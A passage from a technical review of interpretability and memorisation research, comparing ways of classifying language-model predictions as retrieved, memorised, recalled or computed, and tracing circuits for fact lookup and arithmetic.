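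Margin could explain why computed tokens flip more often than retrieved ones. Rounding adds a small error *e* to the final residual vector, which changes the margin by *e* · (*U*ₜ − *U*ᵤ). An error shorter than the distance to the nearest boundary can't change the top token, and that distance is about twice as large for retrieved tokens. Margin doesn't explain why computed tokens flip three times as often in the general model as in the coding model, since their average distance is slightly larger in the general model. The gap between the models may be noise. Comparing flip rates at equal margins on a few thousand contexts would help test both explanations.

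Scott classifies predictions, not parts of the network, and the same blocks produce both retrieved and computed tokens. His recommendation to round the "retrievable tier" heavily and keep more precision for the "computed core" therefore doesn't work, because there is no retrieved part to round separately.

### How few components are enough

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that a few components can be enough for a prediction. Across twelve models by other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the typical number ranged from 2 to 16. By contrast, the participation ratio of 45 and repair with no clear location suggest that a prediction involves much of the network.

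Oskin uses smaller components than attention heads. Each is a single MLP neuron or one of the channels that make up a head's output. His main model, which he trained himself on the GPT-2 small design, has 46,080 of them. For confident predictions, the median counts depend on the question:

| Question | Components |
|---|---|
| How many supply 90% of the winning logit if opposing votes count as negative? | 53 |
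| How many supply 90% if the sign of the votes is ignored? | 23,971 |
| How many of the strongest must go before the top token changes? | 13 |
| How many can produce the token without the others? | 8 |

To find the last number, Oskin kept a set of components at the position making the prediction and zeroed all the others there. The remaining components then recomputed their outputs. A search added missing components until the model produced the original token, then removed as many as it could while the model still produced that token. After he set aside the 12% of predictions that the token embedding could produce by itself, the search succeeded on 115 of 150. Keeping eight random components never produced the token, and keeping the eight with the largest votes produced it only 7% of the time.

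These results don't contradict Scott's, because many components can contribute to a logit even when few are needed to pick the token. For example, if 40 components each add 1 to the top token's logit and 0.9 to the runner-up's, the top logit is 40, the margin is 4 and the participation ratio is 40, but any one of the components would pick the same token alone. Oskin's 53 is the closest match to Scott's participation ratio of 45, since both measure how many components contribute to the logit, although the units and formulas differ.

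Scott could change 22–61% of predicted tokens by zeroing one component, while Oskin typically had to remove 13 components to change a prediction. The results differ partly because Oskin's components are usually smaller than a whole attention head, and because he included only top tokens with a probability of at least 30%, which tend to have a larger margin over the second most likely token.

Oskin and Scott both also find that later components reduce the effect of a removal. When Oskin removed sets of 4, 16 or 64 components, the winning logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of the removed components' votes. Scott similarly finds that about half of the expected flips don't happen, though this figure counts changed predictions rather than lost logit.

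The small sets are not unique. Starting the search from random components usually led to another set of similar size. On average, the two sets shared about 31% of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs had no members in common. Even when a second set exists, a prediction may not survive the loss of its strongest components. The test for a sufficient set also removes the components that favour other tokens, but an ordinary removal test leaves them in, and the second set may not be strong enough to outweigh them.

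Eight components also explain only part of how the model arrived at a token. The model still runs normally at all earlier positions in the text, so the attention channels can bring in results that many other components produced. When Oskin traced everything the main components drew on, he reached 1–3% of the model. His search also requires the answer in advance, and its results are upper bounds because a smaller set might exist.

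Zeroing nearly everything at a position puts the model in a very unusual state, so Oskin also tried replacing each layer's missing output with an estimate from the layer's input. A variant of the search then found a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the missing outputs were set to zero, so the small sets are probably not just a result of zeroing.

Oskin's results conflict mainly with Scott's use of "irreducible" for the whole computed class, although in Scott's theory the word applies only to tokens that no smaller group of components would produce. Oskin's tests don't match that definition exactly, because the components that are kept recompute their outputs, but the results suggest that confident predictions rarely meet it.

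Oskin did not compare predictions with a rule table, so computed tokens might still need larger sets than retrieved ones. His 30% threshold probably excludes many computed tokens. Running his search on both classes of Qwen token, matched for margin, would test whether they differ in anything besides how close the decision was. Pythia would need a modified search, because its attention and MLP blocks run in parallel and Oskin's method assumes they run one after the other.

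## Classifying predictions by training data and by changed prompts

Removing a component from a trained model can show that a prediction depends on it, but not which training text led to that prediction. Some researchers therefore search the training data for the predicted text, or estimate how the model would have behaved without that text in its training data. Others reword the prompt or change the rules of a task and check whether the model still answers correctly. These methods don't need a table of short rules, but most of them classify a passage, a fact or a whole task instead of a single token.

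### Passages a model can reproduce

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, classify passages of 64 tokens. They count a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the other 32 exactly. They then sort memorised passages into three classes:

| Class | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | at least six copies in the training data | software licences, Bible quotations, web page boilerplate |
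| Reconstructed | a repeating or counting pattern | "Go Go Go", chapter lists |
| Recollected | neither of these | slightly varied legal or religious text |

The threshold of six copies is based on the models' behaviour. Memorised passages are usually more predictable to a model than others. In Pythia-12B this difference was largest for passages with six copies and almost disappeared for heavily copied ones.

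Prashanth and colleagues used a public list of every passage in the Pile that the Pythia models reproduce in this way. Most of these passages were recited, at every model size. The recollected share grew fastest, from 4.5% in the 70M model to 11.3% in the 12B model. The smallest model handled repeating and counting patterns almost as well as the largest.

This growth fits one explanation for Scott's rising computed share, which is that larger Pythia models have memorised more text that short rules don't cover. But passages memorised word for word are probably too rare to explain a rise of 7 percentage points, since Carlini and others found earlier that language models memorise up to 1% of their training data. Memorised names and short phrases may be much more common, but a test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row misses them.

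The reconstructed class also shows that a model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it. After "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25:", a model that has learned to continue such lists would write "0xf3" even if the list was not in its training data. Scott's copying rules would cover another "Go" after "Go Go Go", but they would probably not cover "0xf3", so his method would classify it as computed.

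The recollected class is the weakest, because it includes every memorised passage that the other two rules miss. The pattern rule detects only repetition and steady counting, so any other template with few exact copies counts as recollected. A legal clause that appears in hundreds of slightly different versions also counts as recollected, although the model has seen nearly the same words many times.

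### Testing the classes against attention patterns

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these classes correspond to anything inside the model. For passages from the same list, they recorded the attention weights from each token to each earlier token in three large Pythia models. They then trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's class from these weights.

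They judged each set of classes by the lowest F1 score among its classes. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the network identifies with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. With the three original classes and a fourth for text that was not memorised, the lowest score was 64.7%, for recollected passages.

A simpler division, with one class for text that was not memorised and two for memorised text, reached 89.0%. A memorised passage is "guessed" if the first half largely determines the second, and "recalled" otherwise. Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but this explains only part of the gain. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect classification is 100%, the four-class division scores 53% and the three-class division 84%.

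Most of the improvement came from ignoring the number of copies. When Dentan and colleagues merged the recited and recollected classes and kept the original reconstructed class, the score rose to 87.7%. Having more copies makes a passage more likely to be memorised, but does not seem to change the attention pattern the model uses to reproduce it. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after only a few exposures may be an illusion, since the supposedly rare passages often have near-copies or follow templates.

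The split between guessed and recalled passages is less certain evidence of two mechanisms. Guessed passages often repeat themselves, and repeated text produces diagonal lines in the attention patterns, so the classifier might be detecting the repetition rather than how the model produces the next token. It also receives no information about the MLP blocks, which are the usual candidates for storing associations.

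### Training with and without a document

A more direct test of memorisation is to train models with and without a particular document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a document *x* as

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*)] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*′), *x*)]

*S* is a random part of the training data that includes *x*, and *S*′ is a random part that doesn't. *A*(*S*) is a model trained on *S*, and *M* is the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly. E is the average over many such models. If models trained on a news story predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 42%, the story's score is 0.28.

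For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. The researchers could therefore use the same models to score every document, which avoided the far longer process of training a new pair for each one.

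A news report in all capital letters scored 0.65, and a story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A routine notice about stock options, which resembled many others except for the company and the prices, scored 0.04. Common knowledge, such as Zhang and colleagues' example that Paris is a city in France, also scores low because the model can learn it from other documents.

The low scores are intentional, but they make the measure a poor guide to everything a model has memorised. Suppose the collection contains 20 copies of a poem, and each model is trained on a random quarter of the documents. When one copy is left out, the chance that the other 19 are also left out is 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4%. Nearly every model trained without that copy has therefore been trained on another, and the score is close to zero even if all the models can reproduce the poem. Among about 38,000 news documents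 with near-copies, the correlation between the score and the number of near-copies was −0.39.

Prashanth and colleagues therefore expect few recited or reconstructed passages to count as memorised under this definition. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the relation between counterfactual memorisation and other kinds as unexplored. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition unchanged.

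The same approach would work on single tokens. If models trained with a certain page predict "Ephraim" as the lock-keeper's name 80% of the time and models trained without it never do, the token's score is 0.8. Scoring Scott's computed tokens this way would show how many come from individual documents. The scoring would require training hundreds of small models from scratch, and tokens from widely copied text would still score low.

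### Recalled facts, shortcuts and guesses

Models can also get a fact right without recalling it. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have retrieved her birthplace or inferred it from her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases. It tests GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on seven kinds of fact, including birthplaces, citizenships and capitals, and sorts predictions into four classes: exact recall, shortcuts (which the paper calls heuristics), guesses, and generic language modelling, where the next token is not a fact.

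Rewording the prompt separates guesses from more confident answers. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three tokens for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appears there for only one. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" (a record label from Berlin) with "Russia", but doesn't give that answer for other wordings.

Consistency is not enough to show recall, because a model can rely on the same shortcut every time. Saynova and colleagues look for three shortcuts:

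- **The wording of the prompt.** They replace the subject with a pronoun, as in "She is a citizen of". If the original answer is still among the top ten tokens, the rest of the prompt may be enough to produce it.
- **A person's name.** They ask the model in which city or country the name is common and check whether the original answer appears.
- **Overlap with the subject.** They look for the answer inside the name itself. Llama 2 7B, for instance, completes "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim".

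Wikipedia page views also help estimate whether the model has memorised a fact. If a subject's popularity score is above 1,000, the model has probably memorised facts about it. To count as exact recall, a prediction must have a popular subject and be correct, confident and not flagged by any of the three filters. GPT-2 XL's completion of "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore" meets these conditions.

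The examples of shortcuts use invented names, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. It still predicts "Japan" for the citizenship of the fictional Hirashima Hideyoshi, probably because of the name.

For GPT-2 XL, this produced 1,322 examples of exact recall, 8,352 of shortcuts and 3,282 of guesses. Saynova and colleagues wanted clear examples of every class, so they left out ambiguous ones and generated as many invented names as they needed. The counts therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model recalls, uses shortcuts or guesses.

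The main source of error is shortcuts that the filters miss. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects without triggering any filter, and 938 of them were about capitals. The name filter does not cover towns, but a model may well predict a country from the sound of a town's name. The popularity requirement should keep many such cases out of the exact recall class, but a model can have stored a famous fact and still use a shortcut.

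### How mixed examples affected earlier results

The distinction matters because earlier research on where models store facts treated correct answers as recall. Much of it used 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact dataset, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers might come from shortcuts and only about 478 were likely to be exact recall. They couldn't check for guesses because the dataset has only one wording of each fact.

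They then repeated causal tracing on their own examples. This experiment adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually makes the answer less likely. It then restores one internal state at a time to measure how much of the answer's probability returns. The original study had found that MLP blocks in the middle layers were especially important at the last token of the subject's name, and concluded that these blocks recall facts.

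This pattern was clear only for exact recall. Guesses and generic text depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and shortcuts had no single decisive position. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed the three factual classes in roughly equal numbers, the average showed the original pattern again. The average seemed to support one account of how the model completes facts, although two thirds of the examples came from classes that did not show the pattern on their own.

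Another experiment stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject. The probability of the answer fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. A small classifier identified the class from the causal tracing results 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier's most common mistake was to label exact recall as a shortcut, in 52 of 250 cases.

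These results are better evidence of different internal processing than the difference in margins between Scott's classes. But the shortcut examples all use invented names, while the exact recall examples use well-known subjects, so some of the differences may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar names. The patterns also changed when Saynova and colleagues looked at predictions with lower probabilities, so confidence is a possible explanation here too. Comparing a recalled fact with a guessed fact about the same well-known person, both predicted with similar probabilities, would help rule out both explanations.

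### Memorised patterns in step-by-step solutions

Longer answers combine several kinds of prediction. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out the steps before giving a final answer, so one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a method called STIM to score how closely each token follows patterns in the training data. They tested it mainly on the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public.

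A token's local score is the rank correlation between two rankings of the model's 20 most likely tokens, one by the model's probability and the other by how often each token follows a particular run of tokens in the training data. That run is the longest one just before the scored token that also occurs before the same token in the training data. The score ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

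The other two scores replace these counts with how often each candidate occurs together with certain earlier tokens. The long-range score uses the five tokens in the question that most influence the prediction, and the mid-range score uses five from the model's answer so far. The highest of the three scores determines the token's dominant source.

In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appears in a list of fruit. It wrote "appearing 5 times", but the correct number is six. The local score for "5" was 0.81, the mid-range score was 0.24 and the long-range score was 0.03, so Li and colleagues attribute the mistake to the common phrase "appearing 5".

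Local patterns were the dominant source for 67% of wrong tokens in ordinary school maths problems and 47% in problems with unusual numbers. These percentages don't show how many mistakes local memorisation caused, because a source counts as dominant if its score is the highest of the three, even when all three are low. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 20 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the highest of three independent random scores would average about 0.19.

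A computed prediction can also have a high score. Computing 3 × 7 correctly gives "21", which is probably also the most common continuation of "3 × 7 =" in any large collection of text. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual problems, which suggests that the model falls back on familiar patterns that don't fit.

The scores still help somewhat in finding wrong tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was one of the wrong tokens 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token. Another language model, GPT-4o, labeled which tokens were wrong, so some of the errors may come from its labels.

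### Which documents influence an answer

The scores in STIM use word counts to guess what the model learned from its training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate the effect of individual documents with influence functions, which approximate the result of retraining. The influence of a document *x* on an answer is

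influence(*x*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *L* is the training loss, and *f* measures how well the model predicts the answer. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*, *θ*) estimates how the parameters would shift if *x* counted slightly more in training. Multiplying it by ∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ estimates how much that shift would change *f*.

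They calculated this for 5 million documents and two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, such as "(7 − 4) × 7" or the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| Model | Factual answers found (%) | Maths answers found (%) |
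|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35B | 30 | 0 |

The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents outside the top 500. The most influential documents often showed how to solve the same kind of problem instead. A document with the method in code or mathematical notation was among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

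A document with a large influence on one maths question usually had a large influence on others of the same type, such as other slope questions. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such relation. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed none either, so similar wording can't explain most of the relation. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures for this kind of maths instead of retrieving solutions.

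The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the documents that matter most for maths could be too rare to appear in it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. Their calculations also leave out the attention heads and the final stage of training, in which the models learn to follow instructions.

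The larger problem in comparing the influence scores with Scott's classes is that each score covers a whole answer. A solution to "(7 − 4) × 7" includes the numbers 3 and 21, but also phrases like "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", which appear in many maths texts. Some of the shared influence seemed to come from how solutions were formatted. Scoring only the numbers would show whether the model uses general methods to produce them, or mainly to produce the words around them.

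### Changing the rules of a task

A model that has a general method for a task should be able to handle a change to a detail of the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 11 tasks with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The sum of 45 and 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where a carry stands for nine. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, or chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

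A model might fail only because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to check for this. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, to see whether the model carried at the right point. Most results on the altered tasks were better than chance, but they were consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but often relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

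A model that adds correctly only in base 10 need not be looking up answers. It could have learned to add column by column and carry at ten, in a way that does not adapt to other bases. It would then compute every base-10 sum, including ones it had never seen, but fail in base 9, and it would be wrong to call this "reciting". The test could also misclassify recalled answers as computed, because Wu and colleagues did not try to ensure that the altered tasks were absent from the training data. Base 8 and base 16, which they also tested, are common in computing.

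These models are now several generations old, so the size of the drop says little about current ones. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on OLMo 2 in 2025. They changed whole numbers to larger numbers, decimals or binary in maths problems, used rarer fruit and longer lists for counting, and asked for only the last word of a book title to begin with a capital. The table shows accuracy when the model wrote out its steps:

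| Task | Usual version (%) | Altered version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 82.0 | 25.6 |
| Formulas from those problems | 89.8 | 39.3 |
| Counting | 43.1 | 19.2 |
| Capitalising titles | 26.7 | 53.1 |

The altered versions in the first three rows are harder than the originals, which may explain some of what looks like heavy reliance on familiar cases. Binary numbers are longer, so they offer more chances for mistakes, as do longer lists. Capitalising one word is easier than capitalising a whole title, which may be why accuracy rose in the last row. When the model answered without writing out steps, accuracy on titles fell from 87.5% to 47.8%, perhaps because it could recall well-known titles directly.

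According to Li and colleagues, Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) alter multiple-choice tests by removing answer options that a model could match from memory. Like the other altered tasks, these tests measure an ability across many questions, but they don't establish how the model produced any one token.

### The same predictions under different schemes

Three examples show how far these labels can disagree. The first is "France" after "Paris is the capital of", which puts the city first because Saynova and colleagues' prompts begin with the subject. The second is "Ephraim", the lock-keeper's name from a local history page with many copies in the training data. The third is "Lim" as the country of the invented capital Limanaga. These are the labels one would expect from the rules, not measured results:

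| Scheme | "France" | "Ephraim" | "Lim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's rule table | retrieved or selected | computed | computed |
| Prashanth and colleagues | none for a single short sentence | recited, if the model reproduces the passage | none, since the text is new |
| Zhang and colleagues | close to 0 | close to 0 | none, since the text is new |
| Saynova and colleagues | exact recall or no label | no label | shortcut |

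The scheme designed for facts may give "France" no label. If the model also ranks "France" among its top ten tokens after "It is the capital of", the filter for prompt wording excludes the example from exact recall. The example can't count as a shortcut either, because that class contains only invented subjects. A very well-known fact could thus drop out of the dataset because its answer is so common.

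Scott's method has a different problem with the same sentence. His n-gram rules use at most four tokens of context, and the last four words are "is the capital of", so the rules produce the same countries whether the sentence begins with Paris, Ottawa or Thimphu. "France" might be first on a list, "Canada" further down and "Bhutan" missing. The method would then classify the three answers as retrieved, selected and computed respectively, even though the model could be recalling all three facts in the same way.

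"Ephraim" is clearly memorised, but only the first of the two memorisation schemes detects it. The passage counts as recited because there are many copies of the page, but those copies also keep its counterfactual score near zero. Saynova and colleagues' rules exclude the prediction because the lock-keeper is too obscure, and in Scott's table it falls under "computed".

"Lim" also counts as computed under Scott's definition, since no table of English phrases would list it as a country and there is no earlier "capital city of" to copy from. Yet the model seems to have done little more than repeat the start of the city's name. Scott's computed class can therefore include crude shortcuts as well as predictions that required more substantial computation.

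## Recall, copying and arithmetic in traced circuits

"Lim" and "Ephraim" both fall outside Scott's table, but the model probably produces them in very different ways. To find such differences, researchers trace a prediction through the network. They look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task, and test it by changing its parts. If lookup and computation are separate kinds of process, different parts of a circuit should carry them out.

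### From a name to a fact

The view of an MLP block as a memory comes from its equation. For an input vector *x*, the output of a block with *n* neurons is, leaving out constants,

MLP(*x*) = *φ*(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + *φ*(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + … + *φ*(*x* · *k*ₙ) *v*ₙ

Here *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are a neuron's key and value (its incoming and outgoing weights), and *φ* is a nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero or near zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each value represents the tokens that tend to follow the pattern its key matches. The number of neurons is typically four times the length of *x*, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so if *x* has 1,000 numbers, each layer would have about 4,000 neurons.

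Looking up a fact about a person takes more than one matching key. In *Fact Finding* (2023), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how a language model gets from an athlete's two-token name to baseball, basketball or American football. Most of the lookup happened in five early MLP blocks, which on their own gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set. Attention heads in later layers then read the sport from the blocks' output.

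These blocks receive the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, which causes a problem. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that shouldn't make "Michael Duncan" a basketball player. Any linear score *f* has the property

*f*(Michael Jordan) + *f*(Tim Duncan) = *f*(Michael Duncan) + *f*(Tim Jordan)

so if it is high for both players, it must also be high for at least one of the invented names. The blocks therefore have to combine the two halves of the name in a nonlinear way.

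The team found evidence against a single-step lookup, in which each neuron detects certain full names and adds everything the model has stored about those people. If the model worked this way, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. But when the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him, the effects on different facts were almost unrelated. Cutting the connections between the five blocks also reduced performance, which should not happen if each block reads the name directly.

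A third test measured where the model combines the two halves of a name. For each neuron, the team took the average activation for the full name, subtracted the averages for names that share only one half with it, and added the average for names that share neither. If a neuron has activation 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If it adds 1 for each matching half, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Typically, only about 23% of the combined effect on a later attention head came from neurons that combined the halves themselves and whose output the head read directly. The rest went through intermediate steps.

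The team's other hypothesis was that the first blocks scramble the names, so that two people called Michael no longer have similar representations, and later blocks look up the scrambled version. The pure form of this hypothesis was also wrong, because a simple classifier could already read some information about the sport from the early blocks. The classifier's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from block to block, with a larger jump at the fourth of the five. That block contains a neuron that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. A mixture of scrambling and lookup fits the results, but the team found this version very hard to test and considered its larger attempt to reverse-engineer the blocks mostly a failure.

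Recalling a person's sport is one of the clearest cases of lookup in a language model, but several layers have to process the name before it can match the right entry. Where the entries are stored may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP blocks play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, while in Qwen-type models the associations are more concentrated in attention. Scott's main results come from two Qwen models, so an attention head's support for a token in those results is not evidence that the model computed the token instead of recalling it.

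### One answer from several associations

Recall can also involve several lookups at once. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), by Chughtai and others, concludes that several mechanisms add to the score of the right answer and that none of them is enough alone. In an invented example, a model completes "Ottawa is the capital of" using one set of associations with Ottawa and another with the phrase "is the capital of":

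| | Canada | Ontario | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations with Ottawa | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Associations with the phrase | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are the same as in Scott's example of an emergent token, one that no component would produce alone. Under his second definition, "Canada" is therefore computed, although both rows contain only stored associations. The model does two lookups and adds the results. If that addition counted as computation, every token would be computed, because the network always adds up its components' outputs.

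A model can also reach an answer through a direct association and a chain of steps at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million "features", units trained to reproduce the MLP outputs with only a few active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or state capitals.

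One path went from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, the answer became "Sacramento", so the answer depends on the intermediate step. But they also found a shortcut that led to Austin without that step. No single label therefore fits "Austin", which comes partly from two linked lookups and partly from one.

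### Copying against memory

Some experiments use prompts that contradict a fact stored in the model's weights, so that the model has to either copy or recall. One prompt begins "Apple A5 is developed by Google" and then asks who created the Apple A5. The model would answer "Google" by copying from the prompt or "Apple" by recalling the fact.

Scott's labels fit this case badly. If a copying rule needs only one matching token, it finds the earlier "by" and predicts "Google", so the copied answer is labelled retrieved. "Apple" is unlikely to appear in the counts for short phrases like "is created by", so the recalled fact would probably be labelled computed.

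In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick looked for attention heads that favour either the recalled answer or the one in the prompt. On questions about world capitals, rescaling the output of one "memory head" raised the proportion of answers taken from the prompt by 60%. When they rescaled the same head by the same amount on a wider range of facts, including the Apple question, copied and recalled answers both became less common, and more answers were neither. The head seems to deal mainly with geography, so "memory head" is too general a name.

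*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), by Ortu and others, studied the same kind of conflict between copying and recall. It found that attention blocks mostly determine the outcome, with certain heads specialising in one of the two. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, reproduced these findings on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialised heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest evidence for separate copying and recall heads therefore comes from older models and may not carry over to current ones.

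### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic looks like the clearest case of computation, but its traced steps include lookups. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit:

| Step | Result | Lookup? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the rough sizes | about 36 and about 60 | no |
| Combine the rough sizes | a sum near 92 | yes, a stored answer for numbers of about these sizes |
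| Detect the last digits | 6 and 9 | no |
| Combine the last digits | a sum ending in 5 | yes, an entry in a table of digit sums |
| Combine the two results | 95 | no |

The last column uses "lookup table" as Lindsey and colleagues do, for the features that combine the inputs. If every matching neuron counted as a lookup, the two detection steps would also be "yes".

Neither path would be enough alone. If "near 92" means about 88 to 97, the rough path leaves ten possible answers, and the last digit identifies the only one that ends in 5. Combining the paths makes a separate carrying step unnecessary, since the rough size determines whether the sum is 85 or 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

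The model also uses its table of digit sums outside addition problems. In one text, it predicts the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36, and from features that represent the journal's founding around 1960. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active because volume 36 of a journal that counts from 1959 appears in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

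A stored sum can also raise the score of the wrong token. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 directly raise the score of "9", but they also activate other features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27. Measuring only direct effects on token scores would make the 4 + 5 features look harmful, even though they help produce the right answer.

These traces are selected successes, so they show that a model can build a sum from lookups but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these explanations capture only a small part of what happens in the model. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one number and not another.

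### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four other models and reported most of their detailed results for Llama 3 8B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of single neurons with those from another sum to find which ones affected the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late MLP layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

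Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose the answer to a subtraction is 158, and that a second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165 and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three rules, so the neurons together produce the right answer, although none would alone. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons by the type of rule they follow, and call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

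Removing all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on sums to which that type's rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other sums. The model still answered many of the affected sums correctly, partly because other rules also supported the answer. In a version of this test on Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched a given sum reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

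The model's mistakes don't seem to come from missing rules, since the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This is an unusual way for a calculation to fail, because someone who adds in columns goes wrong at a particular step.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. However, they describe the individual rules as memorised, so whether the process counts as "lookup" or "computation" partly depends on whether one looks at a single neuron or at all of them together. The school method of adding digit by digit is also less likely in these models because they read a number such as 226 as one token rather than as separate digits. A model that reads digits one by one might add differently.

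### Neuron groups with different functions

Both arithmetic studies started from a task and looked for the neurons behind it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, went in the other direction. For ten million prompts, they recorded which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most influenced the prediction, and grouped the neurons that unusually often appeared together. They then removed each group to see whether the prediction changed, and separately kept the group while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. Four of the groups show the range:

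| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top token | Without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 6 | "come together to help" | each | their |
| Copying | 7 | "should check the" | Delta (a file named earlier) | location |
| Addition | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

Completing "each other" and factorising 799 depend on different neurons, as expected if tokens divide into retrieved and computed ones. But the phrase group does more than look up a phrase in a table, because it promotes "each" only where "each other" is the intended continuation, so it must use information about the rest of the sentence. And the arithmetic groups consist of the same kind of neuron as the phrase group, with keys and values.

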